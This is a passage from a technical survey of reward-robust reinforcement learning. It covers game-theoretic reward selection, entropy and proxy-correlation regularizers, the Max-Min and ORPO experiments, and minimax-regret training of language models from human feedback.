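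The update in step 3 is the same as in Hedge, but it favors the rewards about which the learner is most uncertain, not those under which its policy does worst. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the algorithm brings the error of all $M$ policies below $\epsilon$ after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{SAH^3\log M}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. In tests with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, going from 4 to 128 rewards raised the number of episodes needed for an error of 0.1 from about 1,240 to 3,153.

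The result is a separate policy for each reward, not one policy that is robust to all of them, but it gives the trainer the benchmarks $V^*(r)$ that minimax regret requires. Chen and Zhang's lower bound contains $\min\{\log M,S\}$ instead of $\log M$. Beyond roughly $e^S$ rewards, which is about 22,000 for 10 states, additional rewards need not increase the number of episodes, because a learner can explore well enough to plan for any reward. Chen and Zhang leave open whether the number of episodes can depend on the structure that the rewards share, as a covering number does, and not just on how many rewards there are.

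### What an optimization oracle can replace

Computation is a bigger obstacle than data, because Hedge updates every reward on its list in every round. A list for the last row of the table would have $50^{400}$ entries. But a reward player can often find the worst reward for a given policy without checking every reward in the class. If the class sets a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each state-action pair, the lower bounds together form the reward that minimizes the return. An optimization oracle is a procedure that finds the best option against any mixture of the opponent's past choices.

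Calling the oracle on past reward functions and playing its answer is follow the leader, which failed when the leader alternated between speed and safety. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, determine how much the oracle can help a better algorithm. If each oracle call counts as one unit of time, their algorithm reaches an average regret of $\epsilon$ over $N$ options in total time of order $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$, compared with $N/\epsilon^2$ for Hedge, up to logarithmic factors.

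The algorithm first draws about $\sqrt N$ options at random. An option is a leader if it has the lowest total loss at some point in the run. The random sample probably contains one of the last $\sqrt N$ leaders, and until that option leads for the last time, competing with the sample is enough. From then on there are at most $\sqrt N$ different leaders, and a second routine tracks them as the oracle returns them. A small version of Hedge combines the two routines.

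No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt N$ in general. Hazan and Koren also prove this for $N$-by-$N$ zero-sum games in which both players have best-response oracles. Their proof constructs games in which a best response gives no more information than one step of a local search, and local search takes a long time to find the solution. For a class with $2^{80}$ corners, $\sqrt N$ is still about a trillion.

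This lower bound is for games with arbitrary payoffs, but in the reward-selection game every payoff is the inner product of two vectors with $SA$ entries. The reward player can therefore follow the perturbed leader. In each round, it adds random noise to the sum of the past occupancy measures and calls the oracle once to find the reward with the lowest inner product with this noisy sum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and suitable noise, the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{SA\,T}$, regardless of the number of rewards. The policy player must choose its policy before seeing the randomly selected reward. If the policy player is meant to play a best response, the trainer can average the rewards from many random draws and let it respond to the average.

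In *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018), Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan show that random noise also helps when losses are neither linear nor convex. If the oracle can minimize the sum of past losses plus a random linear term, the number of oracle calls grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. About $\log_2 N$ parameters are enough to describe $N$ options, so this oracle avoids the $\sqrt N$ barrier, although the problem it must solve may be much harder.

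### Infinite games

If players have infinitely many options with no linear structure, best responses may not lead to an equilibrium. In one such game, both players name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever commits to a distribution first almost always loses, because the opponent can name a number that the distribution almost never exceeds. The max-min and min-max values therefore differ, so the game has no equilibrium.

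*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) identifies conditions that exclude such games. An empirical-risk oracle (ERM oracle) returns the function in a class that best fits a set of examples, and in a game it serves as a best-response oracle. The threshold dimension measures how much of the number-naming game a given game contains. It is the largest $m$ for which each player has $m$ strategies that can be numbered so that the payoff is high when $i\le j$ and low when $i>j$. For payoffs that vary continuously, the definition also requires a fixed gap between high and low. If the threshold dimension is finite, a version of the double oracle algorithm in which the players take turns adding strategies finds an approximate equilibrium in finitely many iterations.

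The bounds on the number of iterations are very large. For payoffs of 0 or 1, one of them is $C^{L/\epsilon^2}$, where $C$ is a constant and $L$ is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that knows the class. Even with $C=2$ and $L=1$, an error of $\epsilon=0.1$ gives $2^{100}$ iterations. Assos and colleagues expect the algorithm to stop much earlier in many cases.

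A better algorithm could not remove the exponential dependence entirely, at least for prediction with yes-or-no labels. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) prove in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* that a learner with access to a class only through an empirical-risk oracle makes on the order of $2^L$ mistakes in the worst case, even if it can make unlimited calls and some function in the class fits all the labels. For $L=20$, that is about a million mistakes, compared with at most $L$, or 20, for a learner that knows the class.

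Learners who know all the questions in advance, though not the answers, can avoid the exponential computation. In this setting, a randomized method by Attias and colleagues needs only about $\log T$ oracle calls for threshold rules on an unknown ordering. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) examines how many more calls deterministic methods must make. A reward player cannot know in advance which policies it will face, because they depend on the rewards it picks. Its best way to avoid the exponential computation is to use the linear structure of the return.

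### Why neural rewards have no general guarantee

A neural network reward class lacks this protection. The return is linear in the reward, but the reward is not linear in the network's weights $\theta$, so the reward player's loss $\langle\mu_t,r_\theta\rangle$ is generally not convex in $\theta$. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) prove in *Online Non-Convex Learning* that no deterministic algorithm achieves vanishing regret against arbitrary nonconvex losses. With a convex class, a deterministic player can hedge by playing the average of two rewards, but averaging two networks' weights can destroy what they represent, as it did for policies.

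Penalizing large weights, the usual way to stabilize a learner, can also fail. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with a single weight $w$ and the loss $(\max(0,wx)-y)^2$. When $wx$ is negative, the output is 0 whether $wx$ is −1 or −0.000001. Pulling $w$ toward zero therefore does not produce a compromise between a positive and a negative weight, and the learner can keep jumping between them.

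Random noise does work in theory. Suggala and Netrapalli show that with $d$ weights, following the perturbed leader has an average regret of order

$$d^{3/2}T^{-1/2}+\alpha+\beta d^{3/2}T^{1/2},$$

where the oracle's answer may miss the global optimum by $\alpha$ plus $\beta$ times the size of the noise. To keep the rate of $T^{-1/2}$, $\alpha$ must shrink as $T^{-1/2}$ and $\beta$ as $1/T$. The oracle must therefore get closer to the global optimum as training goes on, and it has to do so for the sum of all past losses. Suggala and Netrapalli argue that gradient descent often seems to find approximate global optima in practice, but nobody has a general proof that it does. Nor does gradient training usually restart from the whole history with fresh noise in each round.

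One compromise is to train a network first, then let the reward player change only its last layer. The reward is linear in that layer's weights, so gradient steps again have regret of order $\sqrt T$. The guarantee covers only rewards that the frozen features can express.

### When the class is too large to be useful

A class of reward functions can be too large even with unlimited data and computation. If it contains every function with values between 0 and 1, it includes the function that is 0 everywhere. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so maximin again ranks all policies equally.

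An expert baseline avoids this tie, but leaves only one solution. For a policy with occupancy measure $\mu$, the reward that minimizes $\langle\mu-\mu_E,r\rangle$ is 1 wherever the expert spends more time than the agent and 0 everywhere else. The entries of both occupancy measures add up to one, so

$$\min_{r\in[0,1]^{SA}}\langle\mu-\mu_E,r\rangle=-\sum_{s,a}\max\{0,\,\mu_E(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\}=-\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}|\mu(s,a)-\mu_E(s,a)|.$$

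This is negative unless $\mu=\mu_E$. The game value is therefore zero, and the only optimal strategy is to copy the expert's occupancy measure, including any mistakes. An agent that copies the expert but moves a tenth of its time from one state-action pair to another has a worst-case advantage of −0.1, even if the change is an obvious improvement.

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) notes that unrestricted costs lead to exact matching but are intractable in large environments. Classes of linear costs are tractable but generally do not match the expert exactly. Penalizing costs instead of excluding them gives methods in between. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) recounts that each convex penalty on the cost function corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. A large class is therefore an advantage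 when the aim is imitation, but a problem when the aim is to do better than the expert.

A much smaller class can also remove the advantage. Syed and Schapire observe that adding the negative of every feature is enough to force the game value to zero, which means the agent loses any guaranteed improvement over the expert. Their construction also adds a feature that is always 0, so 10 features become 21. This increases the logarithm in the bound on training rounds by only 32 percent.

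Including even one feature along with its negative makes the game value zero, because the reward player can put all its weight on either one and the agent cannot beat the expert on both. Suppose designers know that collisions are bad but not whether speed is good or bad. A policy that matches the expert's speed with fewer collisions then counts as no better than the expert. Designers can fix this by requiring that avoiding collisions carry at least half of the total weight. If the policy improves the collision feature by $g$ at the same speed, its worst-case advantage is then at least $g/2$, provided it does no worse on the other features.

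### When the class is too small

A class that is too small produces the opposite error. Syed and Schapire measure it by

$$\epsilon_R=\min_w\max_s|R^*(s)-w\cdot\phi(s)|,$$

the largest error, in any state, of the weighted features that best approximate the true reward $R^*$. Over a whole run, this error can add up to $\epsilon_R(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ in the agent's return and as much in the expert's, which explains the term $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ in the bound for MWAL.

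How much the guarantee loses depends on how far the agent departs from the expert. Let $r$ be the best approximation in the class, and measure returns on the scale where the weights of all steps add up to one. The advantage under the true reward is then

$$\langle\mu-\mu_E,R^*\rangle=\langle\mu-\mu_E,r\rangle+\langle\mu-\mu_E,R^*-r\rangle\;\ge\;\langle\mu-\mu_E,r\rangle-\epsilon_R\sum_{s,a}|\mu(s,a)-\mu_E(s,a)|.$$

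The sum is at most 2, which gives Syed and Schapire's term. If the agent spends only 5 percent of its time differently from the expert, the sum is 0.1 and the possible loss is 20 times smaller. A small class is therefore less dangerous for an agent that stays close to a competent expert.

A small class also discards information from demonstrations. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) says that older methods with linear costs can imitate poorly partly because information about the expert can be lost when the true cost function lies outside the class. For example, a delivery robot whose features don't include scratches learns nothing from an expert's careful handling of parcels.

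### Choosing the class

Since Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows only as $\ln k$, designers who can solve the planning problem have little statistical reason to leave out a relevant feature. Whether they know its sign matters more. If they also know which features are important, they can express this with minimum weights, as in the collision example.

Designers can also use data to narrow the class. In the model-based imitation method above, the learner keeps every transition model whose log-likelihood is within a margin of the best, and the margin grows with the logarithm of the size of the model class. The same method can work for rewards if people compare pairs of the agent's runs and a known model links rewards to people's answers. If the original class contains the true reward, the remaining class also contains it with high probability, and the remaining class usually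 shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A larger initial class requires a wider margin, so the same data leave more reward functions in the class.

Demonstrations are less informative on their own. If designers keep every reward under which the expert behaves optimally, no policy can beat the expert under any reward in the class, so the game value is zero by construction. The class also includes constant rewards, because every policy is optimal under them. To do better than the expert, the agent needs information beyond the assumption that the expert is optimal, such as the signs of features, human comparisons or a proxy reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng use a proxy reward and keep the rewards that correlate sufficiently with it on a reference policy's behavior.

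## Solving for the worst-case reward directly

A reward player that learns over many rounds can be slow to find the most damaging reward. For some reward classes, a formula gives the worst reward for any policy. Substituting that reward into the game leaves a single maximization over policies. For example, if the baseline is an expert and every reward between 0 and 1 is allowed, the game becomes imitation of the expert.

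The substitution usually leaves an ordinary return minus a penalty on the policy. Trainers have long added such penalties, called regularizers, for other reasons, such as keeping a policy random enough to explore. Many regularizers also make the policy robust to errors in the reward.

### Regularizers as reward players

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that maximizing any concave, upper semicontinuous objective $F(\mu)$ amounts to playing a game against an opponent who chooses the reward. Every continuous function is upper semicontinuous.

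1. For each reward function $r'$, let $c(r')$ be the largest value of $F(\mu)-\langle\mu,r'\rangle$ over all $\mu$. Then $F(\mu)\le\langle\mu,r'\rangle+c(r')$ for every $r'$. A concave function is the lower envelope of its linear upper bounds, so
$$F(\mu)=\min_{r'}\big[\langle\mu,r'\rangle+c(r')\big].$$
2. Maximizing $F$ is therefore a zero-sum game in which the reward player may choose any $r'$ but pays $c(r')$ for it.
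3. The payoff is linear in $\mu$ and convex in $r'$, so the order of moves does not matter:
$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal K}F(\mu)=\min_{r'}\big[V^*(r')+c(r')\big],$$
where $V^*(r')$ is the return of the best policy for $r'$.

If $F(\mu)=\langle\mu,r\rangle-\varepsilon\,\Omega(\mu)$ for a convex penalty $\Omega$, the price is

$$c(r')=\varepsilon\,\Omega^*\!\Big(\frac{r-r'}{\varepsilon}\Big),\qquad \Omega^*(h)=\max_\mu\big[\langle\mu,h\rangle-\Omega(\mu)\big].$$

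Step 1 also guarantees that the policy's return under $r'$ is at least $F(\mu)-c(r')$, so it is at least $F(\mu)$ under every reward with $c(r')\le0$. These are the rewards that the regularizer protects against.

Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is a best response to the worst-case reward. Under a technical condition that common regularizers meet, this reward has the form $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$ for some function $V$ of the state. The Bellman flow equations imply that every policy earns the same return under this reward, so training on it alone would not recover the robust policy, as in the delivery example.

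### What an entropy bonus protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, to the reward in each state. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give the exact reward class behind this bonus:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\log q(a\mid s)\quad\text{for any policy } q.$$

Under $r'$, the policy $\pi$ earns its ordinary reward plus the average of $-\log q$. In each state this average equals the entropy of $\pi$ plus the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $q$. The reward player minimizes the average by setting $q=\pi$, which makes the divergence zero and leaves $\pi$ with its ordinary reward plus its entropy.

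Every reward in this class is at least as high as $r$, because $-\log q$ is never negative. Subtracting the constant $\log A$, where $A$ is the number of actions, does not change how policies rank and makes the protection easier to see. With a bonus of strength $\varepsilon$, the class then consists of the rewards for which

$$\frac1A\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)-r'(s,a)}{\varepsilon}\Big)=1\quad\text{in every state } s.$$

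Husain and colleagues derive a penalty for the entropy bonus that is at most zero exactly when this average is at most 1 in every state, so the two results agree.

Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions worth 2 and 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the maximum-entropy policy picks the better action with probability 0.73. The worst-case reward lowers that action's value by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both are worth 1.62. Always picking the better action guarantees only 1.31.

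The reward player can lower an action's reward by at most $\varepsilon\log A$, and it must then raise the rewards of other actions in the same state. With four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the largest drop is 0.14. An entropy bonus therefore protects against small errors that vary independently from state to state, but it offers little protection against a proxy that assigns a very high reward to a blocked on-ramp.

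For the class of problems it covers, the direct solution can be much easier than playing the game. Eysenbach and Levine compared the two approaches on ten random problems with five actions and noisy rewards. Maximum-entropy learning, the direct method, converged to the best worst-case policy. Fictitious play, in which each side best-responds to the other's history, failed when it received only the reward of the chosen action, but became competitive when it received the rewards of all five.

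### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

In their 2026 work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues build a class around a flawed proxy and a trusted reference policy. Let $\nu$ be the reference policy's occupancy measure and $\hat R$ the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under $\nu$. The class contains every reward function $R$ with

$$\mathbb E_\nu[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb E_\nu[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb E_\nu[R\hat R]=\rho.$$

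The number $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Fixing the mean and variance does not change how policies rank, because other values would shift and scale every policy's worst-case return in the same way.

The worst reward for a policy with occupancy measure $\mu$ follows from geometry. Let $L=\mu/\nu$ be the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the reference occupancy $\nu$ at each state-action pair, and let $m$ be the policy's return under $\hat R$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2=\mathbb E_\nu[L^2]-1$ measures how far $\mu$ is from $\nu$.

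1. The return is $\langle\mu,R\rangle=\mathbb E_\nu[LR]$, an inner product of $L$ and $R$ under $\nu$.
2. Split the ratio into $L=1+m\hat R+L_\perp$, where $L_\perp$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has mean zero. Its squared length is $\chi^2-m^2$.
3. Split the reward into $R=\rho\hat R+R_\perp$ in the same way. The squared length of $R_\perp$ is $1-\rho^2$, but its direction is free.
4. The return is $\rho m+\mathbb E_\nu[L_\perp R_\perp]$. It is lowest when $R_\perp$ points directly against $L_\perp$.

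The worst-case reward is therefore

$$R^*=\rho\hat R-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{L-1-m\hat R}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}},$$

and the trainer's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The penalty applies only to changes in behavior that the proxy does not explain. Suppose a reference policy divides a robot's trips equally among four routes, two on highways and two on side streets. The proxy, average speed, is 1 for each highway route and −1 for each side street. With $\rho=0.7$, three policies that never use the side streets have very different guarantees.

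| Policy | Share of each route | Proxy return | $\chi^2$ | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both highways equally | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Mostly the first highway | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Only the first highway | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.31 |

The worst-case reward for the last policy is −0.31 on the first highway, 1.71 on the second and −0.7 on each side street. The first highway could have a defect that average speed does not reveal, and the correlation would still be 0.7.

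If the true reward is in the class and the policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits, the objective is a lower bound on true improvement. With $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation of the true reward under $\nu$, the bound is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), the earlier method of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead maximizes $m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\chi$ in the same units. This objective and that of the new method, Max-Min, are positive for the same policies, those with $m>\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\chi$. The two methods therefore agree on which policies certainly improve on the reference but can rank policies differently. The condition is hard to meet when the proxy is weak. With $\rho=0.3$, the proxy gain $m$ must exceed 95 percent of $\chi$, the largest gain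 possible for a change of this size.

### Equal or bounded variance

The condition $\mathbb E_\nu[R^2]=1$ restricts rewards to the surface of a sphere, which is not convex, so the minimax theorem does not apply directly. Liu and colleagues show that the formula still gives the global minimum, because a linear function on a sphere has no other local minimum.

Replacing the equality with $\mathbb E_\nu[R^2]\le1$ leaves this minimum unchanged, because $R_\perp$ in step 3 then ranges over a solid ball, and a linear function on a ball attains its minimum on the surface. The new class of rewards is convex. It is also compact if there are finitely many state-action pairs and the reference policy visits all of them. The minimax theorem and the guarantee for average policies then hold.

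The third condition must stay as written, however. If each reward only needed correlation $\rho$ after division by its own standard deviation, the class would include scaled-down copies of every reward, with values arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantees of the two highway policies would then fall from 0.70 and 0.20 to zero.

### Five environments with flawed proxies

In practice, the trainer has to estimate $L$ from runs. Each iteration of Max-Min works as follows:

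1. Run the current policy and normalize the proxy rewards it collects.
2. Train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The exponential of its output estimates $L$.
3. Use the estimates to compute $\chi^2$, $m$ and the objective. Two independent batches give an unbiased estimate of $m^2$.
4. Improve the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits the size of each update.

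Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments. Traffic is the highway case with the blocked on-ramps. In Pandemic, an agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits political cost. In Glucose, an agent doses insulin for a simulated patient, and the proxy measures treatment cost instead of health risk. Tomato is a small grid where the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the fifth environment, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model learns from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provides the true reward.

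The baselines were ORPO and ORPO\*, a version with a better-trained discriminator. All returns in the table are relative to the reference policy, and the worst-case returns leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

| Environment | $\rho$ | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO\* | Worst case, Max-Min | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
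| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.8 | n/a | −0.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

Max-Min had the best worst-case return in every environment except Tomato, often by a very large margin. It also beat the reference policy on the true reward in all five environments, whereas ORPO fell below the reference policy in Pandemic. However, ORPO earned more true reward than Max-Min in three environments, so protecting against the worst case sometimes meant less true reward.

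However, every worst-case return in the table is negative. Each reward in the class averages zero under the reference policy, so keeping that policy unchanged guarantees a return of 0, which is better than the worst case of any trained policy. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from the reference policy and made the worst case worse. By the formula above, the worst-case return of −268 in Traffic corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of about 80,000, so the policy moved very far from its starting point. Training did not solve the max-min problem, and the lower bound does not guarantee an improvement in any of these runs, so the evidence for the gains in true reward is only empirical.

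A second method, Linear Max-Min, restricts rewards to weighted sums of known features. Its worst-case returns within that class were 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. They fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic when evaluated with the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training. The formula for the worst-case weights also requires nonnegative weights on transformed features, which is not equivalent to requiring them on the original features. The weights can still help designers find a proxy's flaws. In Pandemic, the worst-case reward for the ORPO policy put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, the feature that the proxy omits.

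In Traffic and Pandemic, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 feature weightings at each of several correlation levels. Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

### The discriminator and its errors

ORPO's original code updated the discriminator only a few times per iteration. In Traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, the loss of a network that cannot distinguish the two policies. Such a network estimates $L$ as 1 everywhere and $\chi^2$ as 0, so the penalty has almost no effect. With 200 passes over the data per iteration, the loss fell below 0.2.

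The better discriminator cut the share of time ORPO spent on pairs outside the reference policy's behavior from 0.038 to 0.018 percent and improved the worst-case return from −19,600 to −13,500. It closed most of the gap to Max-Min in Glucose but left most of it in Traffic and Pandemic, which suggests that the new objective matters as well.

Liu and colleagues prove that the average error in a well-trained discriminator's estimate of $L$ shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, up to an approximation term, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that $L$ lies between two fixed positive bounds, so it doesn't cover the pairs that the reference policy never visits, where $L$ is infinite and errors matter most.

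### Where the reference policy never goes

The conditions on the class are averages over the reference policy's behavior. If the robot finds a fifth route that the reference policy never takes, the reward player can set that route's reward to minus a million without changing the mean, variance or correlation. A policy that takes the route once in 10,000 trips then loses an average of 100 per trip. This penalty keeps the agent from exploiting the proxy in unfamiliar situations, but also from adopting a better route that nobody has tried.

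To make comparison possible, Liu and colleagues report the time spent on such pairs separately and suppose that each receives a minimum reward $R_{\min}$. In Tomato, the worst-case return is $-1.37+0.0000101\,R_{\min}$ for Max-Min and $-1.09+0.0000309\,R_{\min}$ for ORPO\*. They consider Max-Min more robust because its second term is smaller, but its worst-case return is higher only if $R_{\min}$ is below about −13,500, in units of the reward's standard deviation. In Pandemic and Glucose, the discriminator found no such pairs, but it may have failed to detect them.

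Designers also have to guess $\rho$, since nobody observes the true reward. If they guess too low, the bound still holds for any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the proxy, but it can fail if they guess too high. For example, the robot that mostly takes the first highway is guaranteed an improvement of 0.20 over the reference if $\rho=0.7$, but it can do 0.25 worse if the true correlation is 0.4.

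Liu and colleagues tried values of $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This method does not require the true reward, but it does not estimate the true correlation, because the worst-case return of a fixed policy with a nonnegative proxy return rises with $\rho$ whatever the true correlation is. Having people directly judge a sample of the reference policy's behavior would give a sounder estimate.

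### Regret over answers to a prompt

Language models often learn from a reward model that imitates human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each prompt is a one-step problem in which the policy chooses answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and the reward model gives that answer a score $\hat r_i$. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) protect against errors in the scores by minimizing the worst-case regret instead of maximizing the worst-case score (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

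The class allows any distribution of users' rewards within a given Wasserstein distance of the reward model. This distance measures how far one distribution must move to become another. Only the average reward of each answer affects the result, so the class reduces to all score vectors whose errors sum to at most $\delta$ over the answers to a prompt.

Suppose the best answer in hindsight is $i$. Raising its score by one unit increases the regret by $1-\pi_i$, and no other change of the same size does more. The reward player thus spends all of $\delta$ on a single answer, and the worst-case regret is

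$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The damaging error is undervaluing an answer that has a high score but a low probability. For the worst-case score, the reward player instead lowers the score of the most likely answer, which reduces the policy's expected score by $\delta\max_i\pi_i$.

With three answers scored 1, 0.8 and 0.6 and $\delta=1$, a policy that always gives the first answer has a worst-case regret of 0.8, because the reward player raises the second answer's score to 1.8. Moving probability to the second and third answers reduces the regret until $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ is the same for all three, at 0.467. The table compares the resulting policy with two others.

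| Policy | Probabilities | Average score | Worst-case score | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Maximin | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Minimax regret | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The maximin policy discards the ranking entirely, while the minimax-regret policy keeps part of it. When $\delta$ is below 0.2, the minimax-regret policy always gives the top answer. As $\delta$ grows, the probabilities it assigns to the answers approach equality.

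A real model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues modify GRPO, a version of PPO that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. Each answer receives a bonus of $\delta$ times a weight that increases with $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. The weights come from a smoothed maximum with temperature $\tau$, and $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from the initial model.

The exact theory does not cover this version. The error from smoothing can be as large as $\tau\log n$ for $n$ possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers of 100 tokens and the temperature $\tau = 2$ used in the experiments, this bound is about 2,200, while the score gains are around 1.

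The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model, not used for policy updates, scored the answers. The training reward model agreed with it on 85.7 percent of comparisons. The table gives each method's best score gain during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gain under the judge | Gain under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
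| Robust regret, smoothed, growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Robust worst-case score | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Regret works clearly better here than the worst-case score, which did worse than no protection at all. But the version closest to the exact adversary, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, did not beat GRPO, so the improvement depended on smoothing and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to calibrate $\delta$ and tune other settings. Trainers without a stronger reward model could not do this or tell when to stop training at the peak.

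### Pessimism over a confidence set

Wang and colleagues also compare the two criteria when the uncertainty depends on the reward model's training data. Let $\mu_x(y)$ be the share of answer $y$ in the data for prompt $x$. The confidence set contains every reward function whose error, weighted by these shares and averaged over prompts, is at most $\varepsilon$. Large errors are possible on rare answers because they carry little weight. The reward player again concentrates the error where it does most damage, so the worst-case score of a policy is

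$$J(\pi,\hat r)-\varepsilon\,\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu_x(y)}.$$

The penalty depends only on the most overrepresented answer, whereas the $\chi^2$ penalty for correlated proxies depends on an average over all behavior. For worst-case regret, the numerator is the difference between the policy's probability and a rival policy's, rather than the policy's probability alone.

Either pessimism about the score or the regret criterion can give the better bound. Suppose the best policy gives probability 0.1 to an answer that makes up 1 percent of the data, and the resulting ratio of 10 is its largest. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, pessimism about the score guarantees a policy within $2\cdot0.01\cdot10=0.2$ of the best. If every plausible rival gives that answer a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and no other answer has a larger relative ratio, the largest relative ratio is 2 and the regret criterion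 guarantees 0.04. But if a plausible rival gives probability 0.3 to another, equally rare answer that the best policy never uses, the relative ratio is 30 and the regret criterion guarantees only 0.6.

Another theorem by Wang and colleagues favors regret more strongly. If the reward model ranks all answers correctly and only misjudges the differences, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the maximin policy. But under that assumption, always giving the top answer is even better, so no protection is necessary. Reward hacking involves a wrong ranking, and maximin can then do better. If the top answer in the example is really worth 0, the maximin policy earns 0.47 and the minimax-regret policy earns 0.35. The experiments favor regret when the reward model is right most of the time, but a designer who mainly fears overrated answers has reason to prefer maximin.

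### What remains for the policy player

If the reward player responds to every policy with the exact worst-case reward, its regret is never positive, so only the policy player's regret weakens the average policy's worst-case guarantee. An error in estimating the worst-case reward weakens the guarantee just as a planning error does, and running more rounds does not remove the error.

An exact adversary can also make the last policy robust. The worst-case return is a fixed concave function of the occupancy measure, so a trainer who can optimize occupancy measures directly can maximize it with small gradient steps. In the delivery game, the worst reward is safety when the robot drives fast with a probability above $2/7$, and speed when the probability is lower. Gradient steps of size 0.01 on this probability end up hovering around $2/7$, whereas two Hedge players would spiral away from that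 point. Once the gradient steps settle there, every policy they produce guarantees a return within 0.005 of the optimal $3/7$.

Neural networks lose this advantage because the worst-case return is not generally concave in their weights. Liu and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient of their objective by a quantity of order $1/T+1/N+n^{-1/4}$, after $T$ iterations with $N$ runs in each policy update and $n$ samples for the discriminator. When the gradient is small, slight changes to the weights no longer help, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere. Even against an exact adversary, the robot at the two junctions cannot guarantee more than 0.25 with a single turning probability.

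## Adversarial training with neural networks and how it fails

In most applications, the policy and the reward function are both neural networks. The trainer runs the current policy, takes a few gradient steps on the reward network to lower the policy's score, takes a few on the policy network to raise it, and repeats. At the end, the trainer keeps the latest policy.

This procedure resembles the game that low-regret players solve, but it does not meet the conditions of the proof. The return is linear in occupancy measures and rewards but not in network weights, so gradient steps do not guarantee low regret for either player. Both players also estimate returns from a limited number of runs. Finally, the trainer deploys the last policy, although the guarantee covers only the average of all policies. Neural training often works anyway, but its typical failures come from these differences.

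### Generative adversarial imitation learning

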